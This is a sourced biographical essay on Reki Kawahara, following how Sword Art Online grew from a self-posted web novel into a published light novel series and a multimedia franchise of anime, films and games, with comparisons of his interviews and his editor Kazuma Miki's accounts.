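# Reki Kawahara: from web novelist to author of Sword Art Online

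## How Sword Art Online was written and posted online, 2001 to 2008

Reki Kawahara (born 1974) is a Japanese novelist who writes the light novel series *Sword Art Online* and *Accel World*. Light novels are short, illustrated Japanese paperbacks aimed at teenagers and young adults. Both series are published under Dengeki Bunko, an imprint now part of Kadokawa. The imprint finds new authors through the Dengeki Novel Prize, a yearly contest for unpublished manuscripts, which Kawahara won in 2008 with *Accel World*. By then he had been working for about seven years on *Sword Art Online*, a web novel that he posted online in instalments, free to read and without a publisher.

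The story opens in 2022 with the launch of a VRMMO, a virtual reality role-playing game that many people play together online. Players wear the NerveGear, a helmet that links their nervous systems directly to the game. On the first day, ten thousand people log in and find that they cannot log out. The game's creator, Akihiko Kayaba, then announces that the helmet will fire a lethal microwave pulse if a player dies in the game, and that the survivors will go free only once someone has beaten every boss (The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, *Sword Art Online*). The game takes place in Aincrad, a floating castle with a hundred floors. The first arc, a self-contained long story within the series, is named after the castle. The hero is a boy with the screen name Kirito, who tested the game before its launch and prefers to play alone. Asuna, another player, becomes his partner and then his love.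 After two years, about 6,000 players are still alive, with 26 floors to go.

The encyclopedia also mentions a resemblance to *.hack*, a Japanese franchise from 2002 with elements of the same death-game idea. Kawahara began writing *Sword Art Online* in 2001, according to *Understanding Sword Art Online* (Morrissy, 2017), a long article on the website Anime News Network. He is therefore unlikely to have taken the basic idea from *.hack*, though he began only about a year earlier and was still writing in 2002.

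### The contest entry

*Sword Art Online* was Kawahara's first novel. Most of the available information about the time before it comes from two unsourced biographies, Otapedia's *Reki Kawahara* and Worlds Without End's *Reki Kawahara*, which share so much text that they amount to one source. According to both, Kawahara belonged to a manga club at college and drew comics, but found drawing a tedious way to get an idea onto paper. He preferred making up stories to drawing them, so he tried prose. In the autumn of 2001, aged 27, he decided to write something for the next Dengeki contest, then called the Dengeki Game Novel Prize.

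Kawahara told Loveridge in a 2013 interview, *Sword Art Online's Reki Kawahara*, that he does not usually decide on characters or setting before he starts, and that his heroines took shape as he wrote. Working this way is risky for a contest with a strict page limit, and the manuscript came out too long, by 120 pages if Worlds Without End is correct.

Morrissy writes that Kawahara never submitted the book to Dengeki's contest. Hayward (2014) agrees in *The Accel World Interviews Part I*, adding that he finished it in 2002. According to Worlds Without End, he had neither the skill nor the will to cut 120 pages, and he gave up on the prize. Both fan biographies say the contest rejected him, but that version is less well supported.

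The limit still shaped the book. Kawahara had written it to stand alone, so the first volume tells the whole story, from the locked exit to Kayaba's defeat, and skips most of the hundred floors. This ended the premise that made the series famous after one volume, which Morrissy reports Kawahara has always regretted.

### Online games, and what society thought of them

According to *Worlds Without End*, Kawahara wrote about online games because they were what he knew and writing about them felt natural. He had started in 1998 with *Ultima Online*, an early large online role-playing game, and also played *Ragnarok Online* and *Phantasy Star Online*. He usually ended up playing alone, because many of the games were American and the other members of his party got angry when he could not communicate with them.

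Kawahara never made it into a high-ranking group of players, and he envied those who did for their equipment and reputation. The fan-written Accel World Wiki traces the first book to his wish to be one of those top players, and describes Kirito as a boy who does what he likes without thinking about the consequences. According to Otapedia, Kawahara also called Kirito the person he wanted to become. Morrissy disagrees, and describes Kirito as more of a challenge for Kawahara than an ideal, since a character so close to perfect is hard to write. The two readings may apply to different years, as Kawahara may have invented Kirito out of envy and only discovered some volumes later how little could go wrong for him. Kawahara told Hayward that, as someone who likes video games, he felt closer to the hero of *Accel World*.

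In 2013, Kawahara suggested a larger motive. Loveridge had remarked that the characters in both his series want to get away from the real world, and asked whether he saw this as a common feeling among the young. Kawahara recalled that society was blaming online games for young people who stayed away from school or shut themselves in at home. He had thought this was untrue, so he "might have thought to show it in a more positive light" in his novels.

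Retellings tend to omit that "might". According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Kawahara has said that he set out on purpose to make online games look good, and not like a sickness of society, which is much firmer than what he told Loveridge. He spoke to Loveridge more than ten years after writing the first volume, in reply to a question that had already brought up escapism, and he hedged at both the start and end of his answer. A year later, when Anime News Network asked him about the morality of technology in his books, he replied that he had no plans to focus on such themes and that they might come forth on their own. He added that he always wants to show technology more in a good light than a bad one. His attitude seems consistent, but it is much less certain that he started writing in 2001 to argue for it.

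If *Sword Art Online* defends gaming, even though its game kills players, it does so by showing how the trapped players live. They fall in love and form communities in Aincrad, which the encyclopedia contrasts with the more anxious tradition of *Neuromancer* and *The Matrix*. Kawahara made a more modest claim in his interview with Hayward, saying that a virtual world would have as many good parts and bad parts as the real one.

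### The website

Kawahara was attached to the manuscript and did not want it to go unread, so he posted it on his own website, WordGear, under the pen name Fumio Kunori. The site's motto, dated 2002, was "an experimental world generated by fumio kunori". Moegirlpedia's *Sword Art Online*, an entry in a Chinese fan encyclopedia, dates the start of the run to November 2002. In Tokyo Otaku Mode's *Exclusive Interview with Sword Art Online Editor Kazuma Miki*, Miki, who later became Kawahara's editor, puts the posting between 2002 and 2003. These dates could both be right if the instalments of the first volume continued into 2003.

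Kawahara wrote as a hobby and posted each instalment on WordGear, where anyone could read it for free. He wasn't paid and had no deadlines. He no longer had a page limit, and he had no editor to tell him that a passage dragged, so he could explain how things work at whatever length he liked. Worlds Without End mentions that these explanations were the scenes he most enjoyed writing, and that Miki later warned him they were running too long.

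The first volume of *Sword Art Online* told a complete story, and Morrissy states that Kawahara began new adventures for Kirito only when visitors to his site clamoured for a sequel. Without that response, the novel would probably have remained a single overlong contest entry on a private web page. According to Moegirlpedia, it drew wide attention from 2004 on. Miki recalls that a Korean company offered to translate it before Kawahara had published a book. The deal fell through because he was not yet a professional author, though the same company later became the licensed Korean publisher. Miki also met fans overseas who asked him about episodes that had so far appeared only online, and he supposed that volunteers had been translating them.

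Towards the end of the run, Kawahara began self-publishing printed booklets, still under the name Fumio Kunori. The first, in November 2007, was a *Sword Art Online* comic he drew himself. Two more followed in February and May 2008.

### From Aincrad to Alicization

The order in which Kawahara wrote the web texts is easier to establish than the year of each. The fan-run Sword Art Online Wiki lists them by number, apparently in order of release, and Moegirlpedia matches the numbers to titles and to the later paperbacks. Put together, they give this sequence of main arcs and numbered side stories:

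| Number | Title | Volume in print |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aincrad | 1 |
| ex1 | The Black Swordsman | 2 |
| ex2 | Four Days (in print: The Girl in the Morning Dew) | 2 |
| ex3 | Warmth of the Heart | 2 |
| 2 | Fairy Dance | 3–4 |
| 3 | Death Gun (in print: Phantom Bullet) | 5–6 |
| ex4 | Mother's Rosario | 7 |
| 4 | Alicization | 9–18 |
| ex5 | A Crime Within the Walls | 8 |
| ex6 | The Red-Nosed Reindeer | 2 |
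| ex7 | Moon Cradle | 19–20 |

If the order is right, Kawahara first answered the calls for more with three side stories set inside the castle, during the two years that the first volume had skipped. According to the Accel World Wiki, he had rushed the first story to fit it into one book and now wanted room for average players like himself. Otapedia says he wrote these stories from the viewpoint of someone who looks up at the top groups, as he had done in his own games.

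A real sequel needed a new game, since Kirito had already won the old one. In *Fairy Dance*, Kirito is free but Asuna has not woken up, so he looks for her in a second virtual world, Alfheim Online. According to both fan biographies, the arc began as a joke about two people in the same house who enter the same game, neither knowing that the other is there. *Death Gun* moves to a shooting game and a series of murders. Being able to start each arc afresh suited Kawahara, who did not plan ahead.

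It also let him respond to his own mistakes. Asuna, a strong fighter in Aincrad, spends *Fairy Dance* as a captive waiting for rescue. Kawahara came to regret this, and Morrissy says this is why he wrote *Mother's Rosario*, in which Asuna is the heroine. By the wiki's numbering, he wrote it before *Alicization*, so he had seen the problem years before television viewers complained about it. Both on the website and later in print, he addressed it by adding this story rather than reworking *Fairy Dance*.

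The arcs grew longer as Kawahara wrote. In paperback, *Aincrad* fills one volume, *Fairy Dance* and *Phantom Bullet* two each, and *Alicization*, about artificial minds raised in a simulated world, ten. These counts are only a rough guide to the web version's length, because Kawahara revised the later arcs heavily for print. Miki estimated that the whole web text would have filled sixteen paperbacks. Kawahara had been unable to keep one story within a contest's page limit, but online, length did not count against him. He also began a second web novel, *The Isolator*, in 2004.

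Kawahara wrote *Alicization* almost in one go, he told *Newtype* in an interview that ComicBook.com summarised in December 2018. He got stuck once and took a break to write *Accel World*, which he entered in the Dengeki contest. He then returned to *Alicization* and finished the main story on the website in July 2008, according to Moegirlpedia. He had intended *Alicization* to end the series.

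## The Dengeki Novel Prize and publication in print

Kawahara was still partway through *Alicization* when he began posting a different story on another site, Arcadia, which accepted fiction from anyone. It ran from October to December 2007 under the pen name Semedain and the title *Transcendent Accelerated Burst Linker*. In 2008 he entered it for the 15th Dengeki Novel Prize and won the Grand Prize, the highest award. Dengeki Bunko published it in February 2009 as *Accel World*.

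These dates fit his remark to *Newtype* that he wrote *Accel World* during a break from *Alicization*. The remark reached English readers through ComicBook.com's paraphrase of a Twitter user's translation. The paraphrase doesn't mention Arcadia, which gives the impression that Kawahara wrote the story for the contest from the start. He may have, or he may have decided to enter only after people had read it online. According to Worlds Without End, he tried again because he admired other books from MediaWorks, the original publisher of Dengeki Bunko. The contest was for unpublished manuscripts, so the organisers evidently did not count a free web posting as publication.

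The manuscript was again too long, but this time Kawahara trimmed it to fit. He also dropped the old title because people told him it sounded stupid. He was 34, about ten years older than most light novel authors at their debut, and according to Morrissy, Kawahara has joked that his writing feels old-fashioned beside theirs.

### A fighting game in the street

The hero of *Accel World* is Haruyuki Arita, a short, overweight boy bullied by other pupils at his junior high school. Like everyone around him, he wears a Neuro Linker, a device that connects him to virtual reality wherever he is. He uses it to hide in the school's network and play virtual squash alone. His scores attract the attention of Kuroyukihime, the admired vice-president of the student council, who gives him Brain Burst, a secret program that speeds up the user's thoughts so much that the world seems to stop.

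Brain Burst is also a fighting game. Players duel for points, which they can spend to accelerate their thoughts in everyday life. Kuroyukihime wants to reach level 10, where she expects to meet the program's creator and learn its purpose. To get there she must defeat the game's other leading players, the Kings, and she recruits Haruyuki to help.

Kawahara told Hayward that he began by imagining mobile devices as powerful as home consoles, with very fast networks and flawless virtual reality, and asked himself what people would play on them. He had played a lot of fighting games in arcades at college, and he liked the idea of players meeting and fighting in the street. But a duel lasts several minutes, and a player standing distracted in the road for that long could be hit by a car. So he added "thought acceleration", which speeds up the players' thinking so that a long fight takes almost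 no time in the real world.

Kawahara also used acceleration to give the duels consequences, even though nobody dies in them. The players fight over it because it is useful to them outside the game. He found the characters easier to create, saying that Haruyuki and Kuroyukihime "more or less appeared right in front of me". Morrissy sees Haruyuki as typical of Kawahara's characters because Kawahara has always been drawn to characters with obvious weaknesses; Kirito, by contrast, has few.

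Kawahara said that *Sword Art Online* presents its game as a reality, whereas Brain Burst, the game in *Accel World*, is simply a game. He summed up the theme of *Accel World* as "Games are fun!" Its characters still suffer and cry a good deal, which he attributed to how seriously they take the game. The contrast holds for the first arc of *Sword Art Online*, where losing means death. It is weaker for *Fairy Dance*, where Kirito can log out freely and the danger is to Asuna.

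### Sixteen volumes in a week

The prize brought Kawahara an editor, Kazuma Miki, whose job in 2008 was to prepare *Accel World* for publication. *Kazuma Miki*, a 2016 guest profile from the American anime convention Sakura-Con, lists *Shakugan no Shana* and *A Certain Magical Index* among the hits he had worked on. By 2016 he was editor in chief of Dengeki Bunko.

At a meeting around October of that year, Miki learned that his new author had written some very well-known novels as an amateur. He told Tokyo Otaku Mode that he then emailed Kawahara and asked to read them. "Brace yourself," Kawahara replied, "I have tons." The files were equivalent to 4,200 Dengeki Bunko pages, enough for sixteen books. Miki printed them out, and the stack on his desk was as tall as his face. He hardly slept because he wanted to finish before their next meeting, a week later.

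Worlds Without End says Miki read the novel on Kawahara's website right after *Accel World* came out. Miki's own version is more likely, because the first volume of *Sword Art Online* went on sale on 10 April 2009, only two months after *Accel World*. That would have left very little time to read 4,200 pages, agree on a series and produce a book.

It is odd that Miki found out about *Sword Art Online* this way, since the story had been drawing wide attention online for about four years and he looked for authors for a living. Part of the explanation is in an interview he gave to Dengeki Online in 2026, summarised in English in Anime Corner's *'I'm Constantly On Edge'*. Miki, who entered publishing in 2000, said that prizes for new talent used to work because authors had few other ways to get noticed, which gave editors a lot of say in how an author developed. Now authors post their work themselves,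 and scouts come to the successful ones "in droves". An editor who offers to nurture them may hear "no thanks", so the editor must first show what he can contribute.

Kawahara had the kind of following in 2008 that would attract those scouts today, but he still went through the contest. The Korean company that offered to translate *Sword Art Online* may not have discovered him before Miki did. Miki says that "we received" the offer before Kawahara's debut, which suggests that it reached Dengeki Bunko between the prize and February 2009, though he may have been using "we" loosely for author and publisher together.

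The prize also gave Miki more power than Kawahara in their working relationship. Morrissy describes Miki as notorious for never backing down when he wanted a change, and Kawahara as shy and sensitive. Kawahara found their disagreements hard at first, though in Morrissy's view he soon flourished. According to Worlds Without End, Kawahara used to joke that he was Miki's robot.

### Five years of books in hand

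By Miki's figures, each volume was about 260 pages long, and he must have read about 600 pages a day. Dengeki Bunko published a new volume of *Sword Art Online* every four months. At that rate, sixteen volumes would last five years and four months, until August 2014, before Kawahara needed new material.

He needed the reserve because he was writing *Accel World* at the same time. Worlds Without End says that the two series came out in alternating months, and that this was possible only because *Sword Art Online* had already been written. The release dates show that the series in fact alternated at two-month intervals. Dengeki Bunko kept to this schedule without a gap from February 2009 to April 2012, publishing twenty books by Kawahara, nine of them volumes of *Sword Art Online*.

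The schedule held for exactly as long as he was publishing the older arcs:

| Volume of *Sword Art Online* | Due at one every four months | Published |
|---|---|---|
| 8, the last before *Alicization* | August 2011 | August 2011 |
| 9, the first of *Alicization* | December 2011 | February 2012 |
| 13 | April 2013 | August 2013 |
| 16 | April 2014 | August 2015 |
| 18, the last of *Alicization* | December 2014 | August 2016 |

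At one volume every four months, the last of Miki's sixteen volumes would have come out in April 2014. *Alicization* ended 28 months later, in volume 18. The two extra volumes account for eight of those months, and the slower pace accounts for the other twenty. The series may have grown by more than two volumes, because Miki's stack may also have included *Moon Cradle*, a side story from the website that later filled volumes 19 and 20.

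Revision probably explains part of the long interval. Kawahara did revise *Alicization*, and ComicBook.com concludes from the interval that he kept fine-tuning it for years. But by then he was also still writing *Accel World*, and in October 2012 he started a second *Sword Art Online* series that retells the first arc floor by floor. The longest wait, a full year, came between volumes 15 and 16, when he had been adding to both of these other series.

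### What he rewrote

Kawahara told Hayward that *Sword Art Online* was a rewrite of work he had published online, while *Accel World* was completely new. But *Accel World* had already spent months on Arcadia, so it was new only from the second volume on. He found both kinds of work equally enjoyable and equally painful.

According to Morrissy, the early printed volumes are more or less the web version, "warts and all", and the extensive revisions begin only with *Phantom Bullet*, in volumes 5 and 6. Kawahara may have had little time to revise before then. Miki first saw the text in the autumn of 2008, and the four volumes before *Phantom Bullet* had all come out by April 2010. During that period Kawahara was also writing four volumes of *Accel World* and learning to work with an editor.

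Kawahara regretted finishing the death game in one volume, but by 2008 he had some fifteen more volumes that depended on that ending, including the stories of Kirito's life after the game, Asuna's captivity and the murders in *Death Gun*. To reopen the first arc, he would have had to delay or rewrite the backlog that made the schedule possible. Morrissy writes that the structural flaws are impossible to smooth over and that Kawahara knew this better than anyone.

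He could still rearrange the material and add to it. In volume 2 he gathered four side stories from different stages of the web run, so that readers could spend another book in the castle before moving on to *Fairy Dance*. Volume 8 also collects three short pieces, two of which, *Calibur* and *The First Day*, are not among the numbered web texts. The side stories were removed from his website once commercial publication began.

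Kawahara's development is hard to follow through his books because they were not published in the order he wrote them. *Accel World* came out first in 2009, followed two months later by the first *Sword Art Online* novel, which he had finished about five years before writing *Accel World*. Morrissy dates Kawahara's great leaps as a writer to his debut and his work with Miki. Until he began writing new books for *Sword Art Online*, that experience could show in the series only through the revisions.

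Kawahara also continued to self-publish when he turned professional, releasing another *Sword Art Online* booklet in November 2008, shortly after the meeting with Miki, and two more in 2009.

### A hard book to sell

Miki liked the novel enough to publish it, but he expected it to struggle. Light novel readers at the time wanted stories set in the present, such as school action stories, and anything that felt like fantasy struggled to find readers. By that standard, *Accel World*, with its bullied schoolboy and duels in modern streets, was the safer book.

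The title also worried him because "Online" might lead people to think that the book was based on an existing game, so the publisher stressed on the cover and in the description that the series was original. Miki hired abec to do the illustrations after finding the artist through their website, as abec recalled at the *Reki Kawahara abec Kazuma Miki Press Conference Anime Expo 2014*.

Miki also thought the romance made the book nothing like a light novel. In most love stories, he explained, the interesting part comes before the hero and heroine get together, but Kirito and Asuna become a couple in the first volume and even sleep together, though only inside the game.

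Miki's deepest doubt was about games as a subject. Readers care whether a high school baseball team wins the national championship, he argued, because the team has trained for three years and goes home after a single defeat, whereas the loser of a baseball video game can start again or take the winner out to dinner. He would have preferred characters who struggle in the real world. But he thought *Sword Art Online* overcame this problem because its players die if they lose, so they have to give it everything they have. This is close to Kawahara's own point that the game is a reality.

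Miki gave this account in 2017, when the series was famous and he could laugh at his old fears. He now counts the early romance and the unusual game setting among the reasons for its success abroad, but he admits that he worked this out afterwards. He also thinks the timing was lucky, because people in their forties and fifties had come to see gaming as normal and more readers understood what an online role-playing game was.

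*Sword Art Online* was not an immediate hit. Miki, its editor, remembers a mid-level series with plenty of diehard fans, although Morrissy writes that publication quickly propelled Kawahara to fame. Miki gives no sales figures and calls his account an impression, but he had little reason to play down his own bestseller. *Accel World* did well with critics and readers from early on, though it never became as popular as *Sword Art Online* eventually did.

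Foreign publishers were also slow to make offers. Miki says translation offers from Taiwan, China, Korea and Southeast Asia came about three years after the first volume, which would be the spring of 2012. Offers from elsewhere followed only after the anime began that July.

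## The illustrator abec and the anime, film and game adaptations

Kawahara drew the first pictures of Kirito and Asuna himself. He posted what he calls amateur illustrations, in an anime style, with the web novel because he assumed its young readers overlapped with light novel readers. When Dengeki Bunko began publishing the series in 2009, abec took over the drawing and has illustrated the novels ever since.

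At the Anime Expo press conference in 2014, abec said that the designs of Kirito, Asuna, Silica, Klein and Lisbeth were based on Kawahara's sketches. For later characters, abec reads the manuscript, draws roughs from the impression it leaves and sends them to Kawahara for comments before finishing the illustration.

abec said that Japanese editors usually look for a new illustrator for each title, and that they search the art-sharing site Pixiv, other online communities and personal websites, as Miki did. Neither of them explained at the conference what Miki had liked about the drawings, but abec already had experience as an illustrator. *Sword Art Online Illustrator BUNBUN Celebrates 20th Anniversary Exhibition* (Iikura-Gross, 2025) describes a Tokyo show marking twenty years of work under the names abec and BUNBUN, including earlier light novels and games. The article dates the *Sword Art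 Online* commission to 2010, which must be wrong because the first volume came out in 2009. According to Sakura-Con, abec won the best illustrator award in the 2013 edition of *Kono Light Novel ga Sugoi!*, a Japanese guide to light novels.

### From the books to the screen

abec also has the credit of original character designer on the anime. Shingo Adachi, who turned the designs into figures that a team of animators could draw, described how this worked in Sakuga Blog's *Sword Art Online Chief Animation Directors Interview* (2017). His first problem was that abec's style had changed so much since the first volume that he didn't know which version to follow. abec solved it by drawing a new set of designs for the anime. Adachi expected only clothes that the book illustrations had not shown, but abec kept sending more, including facial expressions, and Adachi stayed faithful to them throughout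 the Aincrad arc.

Many of the book illustrations cut the characters off below the waist or chest, so Adachi couldn't tell how their shoes or skirts were made. Tetsuya Kawakami, who shared the job of correcting the other animators' drawings, said it was unusual for the book side to supply so much detail about the clothes.

The animators had to simplify the costumes in *Sword Art Online*. The trim has two thin lines with colour between them, but when a character is small on screen the lines run together and leave no room for the colour, so the animators settled for a single coloured line. They also had to devise the game's menus, so they collected consoles from friends and imagined what games would look like in ten or twenty years. Time was short, and at the start of 2012, the year of the broadcast, the main staff went away for three days and two nights to finish the character designs.

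*Accel World* has a different illustrator, HIMA, and a different animation studio, Sunrise, whose series began airing a little earlier in 2012 than *Sword Art Online*. The anime's director, Masakazu Obara, told Hayward in *The Accel World Interviews Part II* that the book side had proposed designing the players' fighting avatars from scratch, but his team preferred to start from HIMA's illustrations and Kawahara's own extensive rough designs. Two avatars in the seventh episode had neither a description nor an official picture, so a Sunrise designer made them up.

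### Kawahara at the script meetings

Kawahara told Loveridge that he went to a script meeting every week to make sure the story was right and was what he wanted. He also attended every recording session to check that the actors pronounced his invented terms correctly.

In 2012 Kawahara also had to supply more story for the anime. The single volume of *Aincrad* had to fill 14 television episodes, so the production company drew on the short stories as well. It asked Kawahara to expand them because they were too short for 25-minute episodes. Obara's team at Sunrise did not have quite enough material for a full set of *Accel World* episodes either, so Kawahara wrote an extra one himself.

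Kawahara did this work in addition to writing two series of novels. He said that once the anime had started, requests for interviews and short stories made it even harder to switch between *Sword Art Online* and *Accel World*. That may be another reason the paperbacks fell behind their four-month schedule from 2012.

For the second television series, part of which takes place in a shooting game, the producers brought in the novelist Keiichi Sigsawa to advise on firearms. Sigsawa, who wrote *Kino's Journey*, knows a great deal about guns. The production staff also travelled to Guam to try real guns, without abec, who regretted missing the trip.

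### A film that came before its sequel

*Ordinal Scale*, the first *Sword Art Online* film, opened in Japan on 18 February 2017. It tells a new story, and Kawahara shares the script credit with the director, Tomohiko Ito. The game in this film uses augmented reality, which lays computer images over the real world. MOVIEW's *『劇場版 ソードアート・オンライン』ARアイドルに神田沙也加が決定！* (2016) introduced new characters including Yuna, a pop idol who exists only in augmented reality; Eiji, a swordsman; and Shigemura, who developed the device that players wear.

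Kawahara contributed less to the next two films, *Aria of a Starless Night* (2021) and *Scherzo of Deep Night* (2022). They adapt *Progressive*, his floor-by-floor retelling of the first arc, and he is credited for the story but not the script.

*Ordinal Scale* created a continuity problem for the television series that followed it. Kawahara wrote the film after the *Alicization* novels but set it a few days before they begin. The novels therefore do not mention its events, and an anime that followed them exactly would have had Kirito and his friends act as if those events had not happened.

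Manabu Ono, who directed *Alicization*, told Eisenbeis in *Sword Art Online Director Manabu Ono and Character Designer Shingo Adachi* that Kawahara himself raised the discrepancy at a production meeting. Those at the meeting decided to place the anime in the same continuity as the film and to treat the differences from the books as something for viewers to look forward to. Ono's account is less clear about whether Kawahara also proposed this solution.

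Ono kept the plot of *Alicization* rather than rewriting it, and added a number of subtle references to *Ordinal Scale*. This simple fix made the film's events part of the anime's story, though they do not occur in the novels. It also gave readers who already knew how the arc ended a reason to watch closely.

At the same meeting, Ono's team had to deal with the length of the books. In 2012 Kawahara had stretched short stories to fill episodes, but *Alicization* was so long that the team had to leave things out. The Zakkaria Sword Arts Tournament, about a sixth of one volume, became a 20-second montage. Kawahara was present when the team agreed on such cuts.

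### The games go their own way

The console games depart much further from the novels. The first, *Infinity Moment* (2013), changes the end of the first arc. The death game ends on floor 75 of the castle in Kawahara's novel, but continues to floor 100 in *Infinity Moment*. Later games also have original stories.

Yosuke Futami produced these games for the publisher Bandai Namco. In 2020, shortly before *Alicization Lycoris* came out, he, Kawahara and Miki talked to Dengeki Online about it. *Sword Art Online: Alicization Lycoris Finishes Kirito's Game Original Story* (Agossah, 2020) summarises the interview in English. Kawahara had thought that nobody could turn *Alicization* into a game. The earlier arcs are set in games whose rules a developer can copy, but the Underworld of *Alicization* is closer to a simulated civilisation. He had been just as sceptical about the shooting game in *Phantom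 Bullet* until Futami's team made *Fatal Bullet*.

Work on *Lycoris* began around 2016. The developers came up with about ten ways to adapt the arc, and Kawahara and Miki helped them choose among these, decide which parts of the story to include and settle where to begin. The two then regularly checked the game against the novels. When the developers needed something that the novels ruled out, the two were open to including it. For instance, the human part of the Underworld should have no monsters, but this would leave the player of a role-playing game little to fight, so the game kept the monsters and explains why they are there.

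*Lycoris* follows the novels through the first half of *Alicization*, then replaces the second half with a new story about Medina Orthinanos, a nobleman's daughter whom others look down on. Futami said in PlayStation Blog's *Adapting Sword Art Online's massive world into a JRPG* that the game's theme could not be conveyed without her. He had also hoped to include the Zakkaria tournament because the anime had skipped it, but his team could not finish it without delaying everything else, so the game only summarises it.

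Futami also said in 2020 that he meant *Lycoris* to end Kirito's story in the games. He hinted that he might change jobs and leave the next game to a younger producer, perhaps with a different hero. In *Echoes of Aincrad*, which Bandai Namco released in July 2026, players create their own character instead of playing Kirito, according to Ak's hands-on preview, *【SAO新作】『エコーズ オブ アインクラッド』先行レビュー* (2026). Futami, however, seems to have stayed. To mark the release, the games magazine *Famitsu* printed a conversation between him, Kawahara and Haru Shibuya, a fan of the series who streams as an animated character. The magazine's announcement, *『SAO』原作者・川原礫×二見鷹介×渋谷ハル鼎談掲載* (2026), presented Kawahara as the author, Futami as the developer and Shibuya as a fan, so Kawahara and Futami still appeared in the roles they had on *Lycoris*.

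The game *Echoes of Aincrad* returns to the first arc. An expansion due in winter 2026 adds a side story, not found in the novels or anime, set on Aincrad's first two floors. According to *【SAO】『エコーズ オブ アインクラッド』DLC「創世の巫女」が2026年冬発売* (2026), it also features Mito, a player from the *Progressive* films.

The most expensive edition of the game includes a film, *Unanswered//butterfly*. According to Ludwig (2026), in *Jetzt müsst ihr schnell sein*, it runs about 110 minutes and was made by Polygon Pictures, a computer animation studio. The film's heroes are two other players, Emirun and Rex, who train with Asuna to avenge their dead companions. When the game came out, Bandai Namco had not said whether it would release the film separately.

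### Thirty million books

On 7 July 2026 Aniplex, the company behind the anime, gave new figures for the franchise in a press release that *Famitsu* printed in *劇場版『SAO』完全新作は2028年に公開* (2026):

| | Figure |
|---|---|
| Copies of the novels in circulation worldwide | over 30 million |
| Television episodes since 2012, in four series | 97 |
| Japanese box office of the three cinema films together | over 5 billion yen |

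The episode count leaves out recaps and *Sword Art Online Alternative: Gun Gale Online*, a spin-off based on novels by Sigsawa. Each of the three films led the Japanese box office in its first week. Aniplex was advertising its next film, so it had reason to choose flattering numbers, and "circulation" in Japanese publishing means copies printed, which is more than copies sold. At Anime Expo in 2014, Miki put the circulation at 10 to 20 million and hoped for 30 to 40 million. Even if it was already 20 million then, the publisher has printed about ten million more copies since.

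In Japan, issuing one story in many forms, such as films, games, comics and merchandise, is called a media mix. Miki told Tokyo Otaku Mode in 2017 that the adaptations and merchandise exist solely to make people aware of Kawahara's novels. He argued that novels reach a limited audience and that anime is the strongest promotion they can get.

The foreign offers that followed the anime partly support his view, but the effect on American book sales was slow. In July 2014, two years after the anime began and with the series on Netflix, he was still waiting for sales to jump, though it was early to judge because the English edition was only a few months old. By 2017 he could report that the American translations were doing well in Barnes & Noble's science fiction rankings.

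Miki's view is too narrow as a description of what the adaptations are for, though. *Unanswered//butterfly*, which *Famitsu* called a promotional anime in *『SAO』ゲーム最新作『Echoes of Aincrad』劇中歌を歌う加藤礼愛さんと理名さんは10代* (2026), promotes a game. Miki himself said that fans most likely buy merchandise because they have seen the anime, so the anime advertises much more than books. As Kawahara's editor, he naturally puts the novels at the centre, which probably also helps explain why he and Kawahara spend so much time checking games against them.

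Miki also said that the series became popular abroad by chance, and that he had not thought about foreign readers while working on it. Kawahara similarly told the audience at Anime Expo that he never expected an anime or an American following during his years on the web. There is no reason to doubt what either man said about his intentions. Chance may explain the first foreign fans, who were reading *Sword Art Online* before it had a publisher. But after the anime attracted more, the people in charge made an effort to reach them. Miki attended conventions in Los Angeles, Seattle and France, and *Ordinal Scale* had a premiere in Los Angeles.

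### Hollywood and the next film

Miki thought Hollywood could do even more for the novels than anime. He had long said he wanted to take one of his titles there, and in August 2016 he appeared to have succeeded. Ressler (2016), in *Sword Art Online Gets Live-Action American TV Series*, reported that Skydance Television had bought the worldwide live-action television rights from Kadokawa and planned to move fast. Laeta Kalogridis, a writer on *Terminator Genisys*, was to write the script, and Skydance also planned a virtual reality experience.

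In February 2018, Kalogridis said that she had sold the series to Netflix and that Asian actors would play Kirito and Asuna (Ressler, 2018, *Live-Action Sword Art Online Producer*). Road to VR added that she had written the pilot and that John Zinman and Patrick Massett would share the lead creative role. That was the last substantial news of the project. More than eight years later, no cast, filming or release date has been publicly reported. Nobody seems to have officially cancelled the series, but it seems unlikely that anyone is working on it.

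The next cinema film, *Integral Domain*, is due in 2028. Its producers announced in November 2022 that they were making a film, and Aniplex revealed the title and release year in July 2026. Adachi, who adapted abec's drawings in 2012, is directing, and Yumiko Yamamoto is designing the characters. abec is again credited with the original designs, and Yoshitsugu Matsuoka and Haruka Tomatsu return as the voices of Kirito and Asuna. Kawahara is credited with the original work and the story concept. Aniplex has not yet named a scriptwriter, so it is not yet clear whether Kawahara is writing the script, as he did for *Ordinal Scale*.

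*Integral Domain* will take place after *Alicization*, where the television series stopped in 2020. The novels have continued with another arc, *Unital Ring*, which also picks up where *Alicization* ends. *6 Years Later, Sword Art Online Fans Are Still Waiting* (Williams, 2026) reports that the film will not adapt any of this arc and that the studio has not announced an anime of it. If the studio makes one after 2028, its director may well face the same problem as Ono, because the new film is set close to novels that Kawahara wrote before it.

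## Later books and public statements

By early December 2026, Kawahara had published 77 volumes of his own with Dengeki Bunko:

| Series | In print since | Volumes |
|---|---|---|
| *Sword Art Online* | April 2009 | 29 |
| *Accel World* | February 2009 | 28 |
| *Sword Art Online: Progressive* | October 2012 | 10 |
| *The Isolator* | June 2014 | 5 |
| *Demons' Crest* | November 2022 | 4 |
| *Sword Art Online: Material* | August 2026 | 1 |

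Kawahara also kept publishing his own booklets for about ten years after his debut, selling them at Comitia, a convention for self-published work. *Material* seems to bring some of them to bookshops, since its first volume shares its title, *Sugary Days*, with a run of booklets from 2014 to 2018. Other short stories were given out at cinema screenings or came with Blu-ray discs and, in at least one case, a themed airsoft gun.

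### Back to the first floor

*Progressive*, his retelling of the first arc, also started as booklets. Kawahara sold one called *Continuation: Aria on a Starless Night* in August 2011, and by February 2012 he had sold the opening chapters of the next two stories. The anime began that July, and the first *Progressive* paperback followed in October. He had therefore started the retelling before the anime aired, which suggests that he wrote it because he wanted to, not to meet demand the anime had created.

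*Progressive* goes back to the early weeks that the first novel skipped and follows Kirito and Asuna as partners, one floor at a time. Each floor has its own story with a musical title, such as *Rondo for a Fragile Blade*. The first volume covers two floors, the next three cover one each, and every floor from the sixth onward has taken up two volumes.

In *Sword Art Online: Progressive*, Kawahara returns to the premise he used up in 2002. He can show how frightened beginners learn to fight together and how each floor differs from the last. Asuna appears almost from the start, as a beginner who has to learn the game, so she and Kirito have time to get to know each other and their love story is less hurried.

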